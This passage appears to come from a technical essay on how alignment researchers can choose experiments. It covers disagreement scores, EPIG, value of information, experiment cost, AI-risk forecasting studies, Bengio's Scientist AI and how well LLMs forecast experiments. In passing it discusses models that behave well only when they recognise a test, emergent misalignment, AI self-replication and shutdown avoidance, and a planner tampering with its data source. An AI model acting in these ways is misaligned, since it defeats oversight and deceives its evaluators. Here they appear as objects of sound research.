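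The other step is to add up the pairs. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j(m_i-m_j)^2=2\sum_i w_i m_i^2-2\bar m^2=2\sum_i w_i(m_i-\bar m)^2$$

where $\bar m$ is the weighted average prediction. The last sum is the weighted variance of the predictions, $V$. Putting the two steps together, $B=V/\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is the same for every experiment, the experiment with the highest Box–Hill score is the one whose predictions have the highest variance, and nobody needs to calculate a divergence.

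The variance can also be split into contributions from each pair of hypotheses, which show which hypotheses an experiment would mostly distinguish. In Guo's example, three hypotheses have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict results of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The variance is 0.0676, and the disagreement between the first two hypotheses accounts for 79.9% of it. Researchers with no interest in distinguishing those two could discard the experiment despite its high score.

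The variance is proportional to the expected information gain only when the predictions are close together compared with the noise. Guo proves that the gain is then approximately $V/2\sigma^2$, half the Box–Hill score. The ratio is also one half for the test with a few signs removed, even though its result is a yes or no. When the predictions are further apart, the gain levels off but the variance keeps growing. With a noise of $\sigma=0.22$, the value in Guo's simulations, the three explanations above have a Box–Hill score equivalent to 2.0 bits, although the uncertainty about which is right is only 1.49 bits.

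A more common problem is that noise differs between experiments. Two equally weighted theories might predict misalignment rates 4 percentage points apart in an experiment that measures the rate to within 1 point, and 10 points apart in an experiment with a standard error of 10 points. The predictions for the second experiment have about six times the variance. But dividing each variance by the square of that experiment's noise gives 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the first is far better. Guo simulated choices among ten experiments to see how much noise has to vary before this matters. When the noise typically varied by about 10%, the variance rule picked the same experiment as the full criterion 81% of the time. When it typically varied by a factor of about 1.65, the two agreed only 26% of the time, and the variance rule's choice had a Box–Hill score a median of 36% below the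 best available. Noise probably varies by much more than that among alignment experiments.

### Information about the behaviour that matters

Two hypotheses about a model can make different predictions about many experiments but the same predictions about how the model will treat its users. Neither a disagreement score nor Box and Hill's criterion takes this into account. In an extreme example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, a learner chooses where to measure an unknown curve but only needs to know the curve between 0 and 1. They assume that distant parts of the curve are almost unrelated. The learner measures it at $M, 2M, 3M$ and so on up to $M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information these measurements give about the whole curve increases without limit, while the information they give about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero.

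Their alternative is expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The user specifies a set of target questions, and an experiment's score is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer to a target question drawn at random from that set:

$$\text{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(p(y_*\mid x_*))-H(p(y_*\mid x_*,x,y))\big]$$

Here $x_*$ is the target question and $y_*$ its answer. The formula is Lindley's again, with $\psi$ set to an answer the user wants. The physicist David MacKay proposed this kind of score in 1992, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) already used its current name. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts it to estimating how much a treatment changes the outcome for different people.

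A safety team's target questions could be whether the model will behave well on particular occasions in ordinary use. Suppose it behaves well with probability 0.9 if it has the intended disposition and 0.3 if it only recognises tests. The disguised test then provides 0.10 bits about the model's behaviour on a single occasion. That is less than the 0.30 bits it provides about the explanation, because the behaviour would remain partly random even if the researchers were certain of the explanation.

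Suppose another experiment tests where in the network the model stores whatever makes it behave well. If a result has a probability of 0.99 under one theory and 0.01 under another, the experiment provides 0.92 bits about which theory is right, three times as much as the disguised test provides about disposition and recognition. But if both theories imply the same 0.6 chance of good behaviour in ordinary use, the experiment's predictive gain is zero.

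Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD, the disagreement rule of Houlsby's group, and with random choice. In an artificial task with 100,000 candidate points to label, BALD did much worse than random choice. A larger pool contains more strange points, far from anything the learner will have to classify, and BALD tends to pick them because the committee members disagree most about them. In tests with images of handwritten digits, EPIG had its biggest advantage over BALD when the pool contained all ten digits but only 1s and 7s mattered. Alignment researchers could easily end up with a similar pool if they ask AI models to propose thousands of experiments, many of them odd.

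A simpler remedy would be to remove the irrelevant candidates first. Bickford Smith and colleagues object that relevance is often hard to judge in advance, because a candidate that looks unlike the target questions may still share something with them that makes its answer informative. For example, Betley's group fine-tuned a model on insecure code. That experiment looks like a question about programming, so a filter for experiments about how models treat people might well have removed it.

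EPIG requires more forecasting, because each predictor has to forecast the target questions as well as the experiments. Researchers use these forecasts to calculate how an experiment's result would change the committee's forecasts for the targets. With three predictors and fifty target questions, that is 150 additional forecasts, which take little effort compared with most experiments. Someone also has to write the target questions. In the digit tests, EPIG did well even when the targets were drawn from the candidate pool, but this would be risky in alignment, where the candidates are often situations that are easy to test and the situations of most concern are hard to test.

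### Value of information

A rule that counts bits gives the same weight to a serious flaw and a trivial one. To include the stakes, researchers need to consider what they will do with the result. The value of information is how much better they expect the decision to turn out if they run the experiment first:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,y]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$$

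Here $a$ is an available action and $U$ is how good the outcome is. The first term is the expected value of $U$ if the decision-maker sees the result and then picks the best action. The second is the expected value of $U$ if they pick the best action without seeing the result.

In a simple example, a developer can release a model or hold it back, and all the predictors give a 5% probability that the model has a certain flaw. Releasing a flawed model means a loss of 100, in whatever unit the developer uses. Holding the model back means a loss of 10, and releasing a sound model means no loss. Without further information, the expected loss from releasing is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so the developer releases. A perfect test would find the flaw 5% of the time, and the developer would hold the model back only then. The expected loss with the test is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the test is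 worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

The predictors all assign a probability of 0.05 to this test finding a flaw, so their disagreement is zero and a rule that selects by disagreement would rank the test last.

The opposite error is also possible. This time one predictor gives the flaw a probability of 1% and the other gives 9%, and a study of similar models would show with certainty which is right. The study provides 1 bit of information about which predictor is right, the most that any experiment can provide about two predictors. But releasing the model is the better choice whenever the probability of the flaw is below 10%, so the developer would release it whichever predictor was right, and the study has no value for this decision. A perfect test of the model itself would still be worth 4.5, since the average probability is still 5%.

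If the second predictor gives 19% instead of 9%, the study becomes valuable. The average probability is then 10%, and releasing and holding back both have an expected loss of 10. If the study supports the predictor who gave 1%, the developer releases, with an expected loss of 1. If it supports the other, the developer holds back, with a loss of 10. The average is 5.5, so the study is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

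| Experiment | Predictors' probabilities of the flaw | Disagreement about the result, in bits | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test for the flaw | 5%, 5% | 0 | 4.5 |
| Study showing which predictor is right | 1%, 9% | 1 | 0 |
| Study showing which predictor is right | 1%, 19% | 1 | 4.5 |

Value also depends on probability differently than entropy does. If the flaw has probability $p$, the perfect test is worth $90p$ when $p$ is at most 10%, and $10(1-p)$ above that. Its value peaks at 9 when $p$ is 10%, where the developer is indifferent between releasing the model and holding it back. At 50%, where uncertainty about the flaw is greatest, the test is worth only 5. The developer would hold the model back without the test, so the test helps only if it shows that there is no flaw and the model can be released.

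Real tests make mistakes, which can remove some or all of their value. Suppose the probability of a flaw is again 5%, and a test detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 30%, and the developer holds back. After no alarm, it is about 1%, and the developer releases. This test is worth 2.65. A weaker test detects half of all flaws and raises a false alarm on 30% of sound models. An alarm from this test raises the probability only to 8%, which is still below the threshold. The test provides about 0.006 bits of information, but it is worth nothing because the developer releases whatever the result. Several such tests could be worth something together.

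This is difficult in practice because someone has to list the possible actions and put numbers on the outcomes. A developer deciding on a release can at least attempt this. It is much harder for basic research, where a result may influence many decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Scoring a high-value study at zero because no current decision depends on it would be a mistake. For basic research, bits of information about a carefully chosen hypothesis are a reasonable substitute. Even without numbers, researchers can ask what they would do after each possible result. If the answer is the same every time, the experiment needs some other justification.

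### Including the cost of the experiment

If researchers can express the value of an experiment's information and the experiment's cost in the same unit, they should run it only if the value is higher. No test can be worth more than a perfect one. In the example, a perfect test for the flaw is worth 4.5 to the developer, so a test that costs 5 isn't worth running however good it is.

Bits and money have no common unit, so a natural rule is to divide an experiment's expected gain in bits by its cost. This rule can go wrong if the experiment is one of a series, because a cheap experiment that leaves more uncertainty may lead to expensive ones later.

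The Robot Scientist, which King, Whelan and colleagues described in *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist* (2004), took this into account. It investigated which yeast genes are responsible for which steps in making certain amino acids. A yeast strain that lacks one of these genes cannot make some chemical it needs, and grows only if the experimenter supplies it. The program generated hypotheses about what a gene does, chose a strain and a set of chemicals to add, and had a laboratory robot run the experiment. It then discarded the hypotheses that had predicted the wrong result and chose the next experiment. The chemicals differed greatly in price.

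The program looked for the experiment that would narrow the hypotheses to one at the lowest expected total cost. In simplified form, it estimated that cost as the price of the experiment, plus the number of further experiments it expected to need times the average price of the other experiments. It estimated the number of further experiments from the entropy of the hypotheses that would be left after it ran the first, since a yes-or-no experiment can remove at most one bit of entropy.

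For example, take four equally likely hypotheses and two possible experiments. One costs 10 and divides the hypotheses two against two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The other costs 2 and divides them one against three, which leaves an average of 1.19 bits. If further experiments cost 5 on average, the estimates are 10 + 5 = 15 and 2 + 5.9 = 7.9, so the cheap experiment is better. If further experiments cost 50, the estimates are 60 and 61.4, so the expensive one is slightly better. Dividing bits by cost would favour the cheap experiment in both cases.

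King and colleagues report that this strategy was competitive with human experimenters. It cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The problem suited the method, because the hypotheses gave definite predictions and the program was reconstructing parts of a pathway that biologists already understood. Experiments on language models give noisier results, and often no hypothesis makes a definite prediction about them. But these experiments vary enormously in cost, so a selection rule that ignores cost would waste a lot of money.

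### How much the best questions about AI risk resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this kind of scoring to one of the largest disagreements about AI, which is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. Its researchers scored questions about future events, but the same arithmetic applies to experiments.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-term forecasts. They asked each for events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction, and turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. For a selection of these, eight superforecasters and eleven other experts estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. If $U$ is extinction and $c$ is the event, the score is

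$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. McCaslin and colleagues call this the "value of information", but by the definitions above it is an expected information gain, since it involves no action and no cost. They divide it by the entropy of the forecaster's current estimate to obtain the percentage of the uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. This makes different forecasters comparable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty to begin with.

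Both groups expected even their best questions to remove little of their uncertainty. The superforecasters' best question was whether, by 2050, AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. On average, they expected the answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty. The experts' best question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and, by several indicators, aligned. The six experts who assessed it expected the answer to remove 14.7% on average.

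One person could change these averages a lot. The superforecasters' best question about events before 2030 was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. Its average score was 3.6%. One of the eight respondents gave the event a 0.5% probability but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25% of that person's uncertainty. The other seven respondents' scores must have averaged about 0.5%.

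Asking experts what would change their minds produced better questions than choosing them by popularity. McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from this method with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the expert method were nine times as informative on average. One of the popular questions, about whether an AI would pass a famous Turing test bet, scored only 0.27%.

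In the institute's other 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated what would bring two opposing camps together. They had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spend eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20% among the worried and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments.

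Rosenberg and colleagues scored questions by how much the answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, one from each camp. One of the highest-scoring questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI systems could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Some other questions were expected to widen the gap.

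One reason for the small effect is arithmetical. People must expect their estimate after the answer to equal, on average, their estimate now, or they should change it already. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% would move to 30% if a dangerous ability appeared and to 10% if it didn't, while a sceptic would stay near zero either way. If both give the ability a 50% chance of appearing, the expected gap is still 20 points. Two people who assign the same probabilities to an experiment's possible results therefore can't expect it to narrow the gap between them. If the sceptic instead gives the ability a 10% chance, and a neutral observer gives it 25%, the observer should expect the gap to shrink to 15 points. In the study, most of the disagreement about 2100 did not depend on different expectations for 2030. The camps differed more about the longer term. The worried group's median date for AI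 to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The most informative questions for the worried group were about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. An experiment chosen to inform one group would often not change the other's views. All of these scores depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and most of the questions in the second study will not have answers until 2030.

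Resolving a small percentage of the uncertainty can still matter a great deal to a decision. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a score of about 5% with a person who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. A government that shared these beliefs and would restrict AI development whenever the risk exceeded 10% would have a 20% chance of changing its policy, while one with a threshold of 50% would keep its policy either way.

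## Who the predictors are

The meaning of a high disagreement score depends on the kind of predictors involved, because the score is calculated only from their probabilities and doesn't reflect why they differ. Two theories may disagree because the existing evidence fits both, in which case researchers can use an experiment to learn something that nobody knows yet. Two AI models may disagree just as much because a published result was available to only one of them. Looking up the result would then be less work than running the experiment.

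### Samples and copies of a single model

The easiest committee to set up is one language model that answers the same question many times. Its answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. If the model forecasts a 0.6 chance of a yes and researchers ask only for a yes or no, about six answers in ten will be yes, and the vote entropy will be 0.97 bits. This entropy reflects only the model's own uncertainty, but counting the answers as votes makes it look like disagreement.

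Asking for probabilities avoids this, but the samples may still differ. When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning might include a consideration in one sample and lead to an answer of 0.8, then omit it in the next and lead to 0.3. Researchers can resolve most of these differences without running an experiment, by putting all the considerations into the question and asking again.

Another option is to rely on one model's confidence. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on records of about 497,000 machine-learning programs to predict what a new program will print, including errors and scores. On 1,700 programs held out of the training data, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models they prompted without this training. During a search for better programs,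 their system generally runs a program only if the model's confidence is low, which saved running time and broadly maintained performance. Whether a program crashes depends little on chance, so low confidence mostly reflects the model's limitations. Where results are noisier, this rule has the same weakness as maximum entropy sampling.

Researchers can also train several copies of a model on the same data from different random starts. The copies should mostly agree when the data determine the answer, but may disagree otherwise. Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, points out that many causal theories fit any given dataset, and that ordinary training may leave a network relying on just one of them. If ten copies relied on different theories, their disagreement would show which questions the data leave open. But the copies share an architecture and a training method, which may favour the same theory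 every time. Training a leading language model ten times would also be extremely expensive, so the copies would probably be fine-tuned versions of one model, which share everything it learned in pretraining.

### Models from different developers

Models from different developers differ in training data, training methods and ability. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The task was to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, and the proposed change was to add a column showing whether the giver's username is known. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 units, where a unit is the typical spread of results on that task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, predicted a decline of 0.54. The actual improvement was 2.75, presumably because a known giver means that somebody granted the request.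 Both models had the same code and description, so a careful reader could have worked out most of what the experiment revealed.

Differences in knowledge are easier to remove. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* compares how well thirteen models rank proposed changes to the training of a small language model. Without records of earlier experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 across models. With these records, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records did better than the best without them. The paper measures accuracy rather than disagreement, but the result suggests that researchers should give every predictor the same past results before comparing forecasts. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to concern a question that those results leave open.

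Models can also be too similar. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and some models are closely related. If nine near-identical models assign a result a probability of 0.9 and one unrelated model assigns it 0.1, the disagreement with equal weights is 0.21 bits. Counting the nine as a single predictor raises it to 0.53 bits. It therefore makes sense to give each family of models an equal share of the weight, however many members it has.

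### Theories and people

A committee of explicit theories comes closest to what the formulas assume. For example, the erosion and persona theories of emergent misalignment make different assumptions about what fine-tuning does. When two theories fit all the results so far but give different forecasts for the next experiment, their disagreement reflects a real gap in the evidence.

Forecasts are hard to get because neither theory comes with an equation for the probability that a base model will become misaligned. A person or an AI model has to work out what each theory implies. Researchers can have several people derive forecasts from each theory independently. If forecasts from one theory differ as much as forecasts from rival theories, the theories are too vague for the experiment to test. Language models may also help design the experiments. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses them for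 Bayesian experiment design, to look for models of the mechanism behind a system's behaviour.

Disagreement between human camps is harder to interpret. People in a camp read the same arguments and talk to one another, so ten members do not provide ten independent forecasts. Their views may also reflect what they count as harm, or how far they trust evidence from present models. A large disagreement between camps may not lead to different forecasts for any experiment. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried group and the sceptics differed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so they might give nearly the same forecast for a month-long experiment. Camps are more useful as a source of theories. Researchers can ask each side how it thinks AI systems work and what that implies for a particular experiment, then compare those forecasts.

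### Bengio's Scientist AI

In the Scientist AI design, the committee consists of theories weighted by their posterior probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that generates theories to explain the observed data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and if it is short. Ten extra bits in a theory's description reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. There are far too many theories to list, so neural networks learn to approximate both the weights and the averages.

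The main purpose is safety. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the system should report an intermediate probability of harm rather than settle on either theory. A rule for selecting experiments also needs this information, because it shows where plausible theories conflict.

Bengio's own texts are cautious about experiments. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio models the system on "ideal non-experimental scientists" and compares it to a pure physicist who never does an experiment. He suggests banning powerful AI systems that act in the world on their own, including "experimentalists", unless someone proves them safe. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk, likewise describes a theoretical scientist that plans no experiments, but adds that people could use it for planning them later. (ELK, eliciting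 latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains how the planning might work. The proposal is to train an experiment generator, a network that produces an experiment more often if the experiment would provide more information about the theories. To train it cheaply, the designers would first train another network to estimate that information from simulated examples. In slightly simplified form, each example takes four steps:

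1. Generate a candidate experiment.
2. Draw a theory at random, in proportion to its posterior probability.
3. Draw a result from that theory's forecast for the experiment.
4. Divide the probability of the result under that theory by its average probability under all the theories, and take the logarithm.

The disagreement score is the average of these logarithms. Suppose two equally probable theories assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a yes. If the chosen theory favours the simulated result, the logarithm is log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85. Otherwise it is log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −2.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which matches the entropy identity. People would then run the real experiments, or simulate them, and add the results to the data.

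An experiment planner might look for ways to tamper with the source of its information, so under the proposal the designers would exclude such tampering from the experiments it can consider. They would also have the Scientist AI screen out dangerous experiments. One suggested use of the Scientist AI is to find alignment experiments that could show whether it is possible to build a reliably safe superintelligent agent.

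Most of this has not been demonstrated. According to the 2025 proposal, nobody had yet tried the necessary algorithms at the scale of the leading AI systems, as far as its authors knew. The proposal also says that the search may miss good theories, and compares it to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The designers would include all the theories that human scientists have proposed, but this does not help if nobody has thought of the right one.

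In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, provided that it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Any choice of experiments would therefore presumably fall to the separate, auditable program that surrounds the predictor. Their definition of honesty allows for mistakes, since the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the model is misspecified. Their claims about accuracy are asymptotic, describing what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. A crucial early step converts ordinary text into statements that are certainly true, such as "this author claimed X", but they list only requirements for this step and give no completed algorithm. None of this tests whether the system would give sensible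 weights to theories about AI behaviour, or whether its chosen experiments would teach researchers more than random ones.

### How well AI models forecast machine-learning experiments

Researchers can already ask language models for forecasts, although current models do not produce a posterior over theories. Bansal and colleagues tested five models as forecasters. They instructed three models to propose changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, aiming to improve the score in half the cases and worsen it in the other half. The same three models then made the changes. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 of the 288 ideas. Each forecaster saw the current program, its score, the idea and the resulting code change, then predicted the new score.

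In the table, R² is the share of variance that predictions and outcomes have in common, and the slope is how much the predicted change rises for each unit of actual change. The last column can be calculated from R² and the slope.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope | Average actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.7 |
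| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.6 |

The forecasts are clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Under a simple statistical model, a forecaster's top-ranked idea achieves a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, which is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

Researchers should not scale the models' forecasts up, even though Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates how much a change will affect the score. When the score improved by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But a forecaster with incomplete information should predict smaller changes than the ones that occur, because it cannot foresee everything that causes them. If $p$ is the predicted change and $a$ the actual change, the slope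 in the table is $\text{cov}(p,a)/\text{var}(a)$, and the last column, the average actual change per unit predicted, is $\text{cov}(p,a)/\text{var}(p)$. Their product is $R^2$. A well-calibrated forecaster has a value of 1 in the last column, so its slope equals its $R^2$. All five models have slopes above their $R^2$, so the actual changes were on average 20% to 40% smaller than the models predicted.

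Accuracy also varied greatly by task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another. Models showed no sign of being more optimistic about their own ideas, which is reassuring for anyone who wants them to both propose and forecast experiments. The study ran each idea only once, on small problems with a 15-minute limit, so nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster could have done. Four of the five authors work at Autolab AI, whose name suggests a commercial interest in automated research.

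Language models forecast experiments substantially better when they can see past results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* draws on 2,653 experiments, which took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, across nine research settings ranging from pretraining to the speed of a finished model. In five settings, giving the model earlier results from the same setting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other settings helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining settings. Past results helped more than extra reasoning. In one setting, going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

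Past results can go out of date, though. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a forecaster of this kind to train another model to propose better experiments. The training favoured proposals that the forecaster overrated, and when the forecaster had only a fixed set of past results, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the proposals the forecaster rated highest and giving it the results.

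Most of these experiments test performance rather than alignment. They measure how well a system predicts text or solves problems, or how efficiently it runs. As with the earlier results on benchmark scores, high accuracy here does not show that the models could forecast new kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasters in the studies by Bansal's group and in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* also gave single numbers, which researchers would have to convert into probabilities before calculating disagreement in bits.

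### When a weak predictor's dissent should count

If Kimi K3 disagrees with four more accurate models, the most likely explanation is that Kimi K3 is wrong. If all five models have equal weight, its errors could still determine which experiments researchers run. Researchers can correct for this with Bayes' rule by multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to each past result.

Suppose predictors A, B and C have each forecast the same ten yes-or-no experiments, always giving a probability of 0.8 to the result they expected. A and B were each right seven times, while C was right five times, no better than guessing. Getting one more forecast right multiplies a predictor's weight by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A and B each got two more right than C, so each now has 16 times C's weight. The table shows their disagreement, in bits, about two new experiments.

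| Experiment | Forecasts of A, B and C | Equal weights | Weights 4 : 4 : 1 | Weights 16 : 16 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C dissents | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| A and B conflict | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The experiment where only C disagrees ranks far ahead of the one where A and B disagree if the predictors are weighted equally, but the second experiment scores nearly four times as high as the first if the weights come from Bayes' rule.

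Ten results are weak evidence for such a large change. Someone guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. The change is this large because Bayes' rule is applied as if one predictor's probabilities were exactly right. Taking the square root of the ratios is a simple precaution, and it gives weights of 4 : 4 : 1. The two experiments then score almost the same, and researchers with enough money might run both.

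Researchers can correct each numerical forecast using the predictor's record. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 unit, its past results suggest an average improvement of 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The same prediction from Kimi K3 suggests an average improvement of 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. For a predictor with an R² of zero, the correction would produce the same broad distribution whatever number it predicted, so its disagreement about a particular experiment would not affect the score.

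Each predictor's weight should also reflect its record on the kind of experiment being predicted. GPT-6 Astra's results show that a predictor can be excellent on one task and useless on another, and a poor record on performance experiments does not necessarily mean poor judgement about misbehaviour. Until predictors have a record on alignment experiments, there is little reason to give them very unequal weights.

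A weak predictor may still have noticed something that the others missed. The study by Bansal and colleagues tested an idea to regularise a dog-breed classifier more strongly, which means penalising large parameter values. Opus 5.5 predicted a decline of 1.29 units and Kimi K3 a decline of 0.17, but the score improved by 1.00. Kimi K3 probably came closer because it tends to predict small changes, which will often put it closer when a stronger model makes a large error, and not because it understood the problem better. The reasons behind a forecast are more informative than one success. Researchers can show the dissenting predictor the same past results as the others, and show the others its argument. If the dissenter then changes its forecast, the researchers have avoided an unnecessary experiment. If it does not, and the others can't explain why it is wrong, its forecast deserves more weight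 than its record alone would justify.

This matters most when the accurate predictors share an error. Suppose two experts with good records had given a probability of 0.1 that training on insecure code would cause broad misalignment, while someone with a poor record had given 0.9. With weights of 16:16:1, the experiment would have scored only 0.07 bits, even though the third predictor was right.

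## Disagreement against random choice in experiments and simulations

Choosing experiments at random requires no forecasts, so selecting them by disagreement is worthwhile only if it teaches researchers more. Two recent studies found that selecting by disagreement beats random choice by a wide margin, and two others found that it usually does worse. All four used simulations or small trained models whose workings the researchers already knew, so they could check the conclusions against the truth. None involved alignment experiments. The results seem to conflict mainly because only the favourable studies used hypotheses that could match the truth.

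### When the hypotheses include the truth

The largest reported gain comes from ATLAS, which uses small neural networks as hypotheses about how an agent learns from rewards. Éltető and colleagues tested it on two simulated agents that repeatedly choose between two options and receive either a reward or nothing. One agent, a Q-learner, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. The other, a leaky actor-critic, adjusts its preferences by comparing each reward with the recent average, and these preferences gradually fade. Each experiment is a table that fixes in advance which options will give a reward on which trials.

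ATLAS starts with two random experiments and then repeats this cycle:

1. Train networks ranging from very simple to complex on all the data so far, and pick a few, favouring those that best predict data left out of their training.
2. Fill in a reward table at random. Flip one entry at a time, and keep the change if it makes the networks' predicted behaviour differ more. Stop when no flip helps.
3. Repeat step 2 from 128 random starting tables, and run the best resulting table on the real agent.
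4. Add the agent's choices to the data.

This search finds experiments that random choice would almost never produce. In the table that best distinguished a very slow learner from a faster one, only one option was rewarded for a while, then both, then only the other, with an occasional reward withheld. The switches came when the two learners had begun to behave alike.

Éltető and colleagues compared eight runs of ATLAS with ten runs of random tables, in which each entry gave a reward with probability 0.5. After 100 experiments, models trained on ATLAS's data predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as models trained on 1,000 random experiments. They also had the correct internal structure for both agents in all eight runs, a result that took 1,000 experiments with random tables. In how closely a model's internal states tracked the agent's, 100 ATLAS experiments equalled 500 random ones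 for the Q-learner. The claim that ATLAS needs five to ten times fewer experiments rests on these comparisons. Models trained on ATLAS's data predicted the Q-learner's choices significantly better than those trained on random data after 20 experiments, but the actor-critic's only after 100, so a laboratory that could run only 20 experiments might have seen no benefit.

The exact type of network on the committee made little difference. When Éltető and colleagues replaced their sparse, interpretable networks with ordinary recurrent ones, the resulting data led to slightly worse predictions but no significant difference on the other two measures. Both types are flexible enough to imitate the agents closely.

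Guo's simulations show how much forecast error a rule of this kind can tolerate. As before, his program can run four of ten experiments to find out which of five explanations is true, and it chooses them by the variance rule. With probability 0.58, the evidence it starts with makes a wrong explanation look better than it should. Guo then either added random errors to the forecasts or made the measurements noisier than the program assumed. The table gives the percentage of 1,250 tasks in which each rule identified the right explanation. "Testing the favourite" means picking the experiment that best separates the most probable explanation from the average of the others.

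| Condition | Random choice | Testing the favourite | Highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Forecast errors of size 0.5 | 75.3% | 91.1% | 94.3% |
| Forecast errors of size 1.0 | 50.3% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Twice the assumed noise | 86.3% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| Three times the assumed noise | 73.8% | 92.1% | 94.7% |

With accurate forecasts, random choice does almost as well as anything else, because four experiments out of ten are usually enough. The variance rule's lead is largest when the problem is moderately hard, and it shrinks when the forecasts become very poor. Most of the gain comes from using the forecasts at all. With errors of size 0.5, the variance rule beats random choice by 19 percentage points, and testing the favourite beats random choice by 16. Choosing by expected information gain instead of variance changed the results by less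 than one point in every row.

Random choice does worse when there are more explanations and experiments. With twelve explanations and 24 possible experiments, and still only four experiments allowed, it found the right explanation 52.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the variance rule. Alignment researchers are likely to have far more than 24 experiments to choose from, so this comparison may be more relevant to them than the one with ten.

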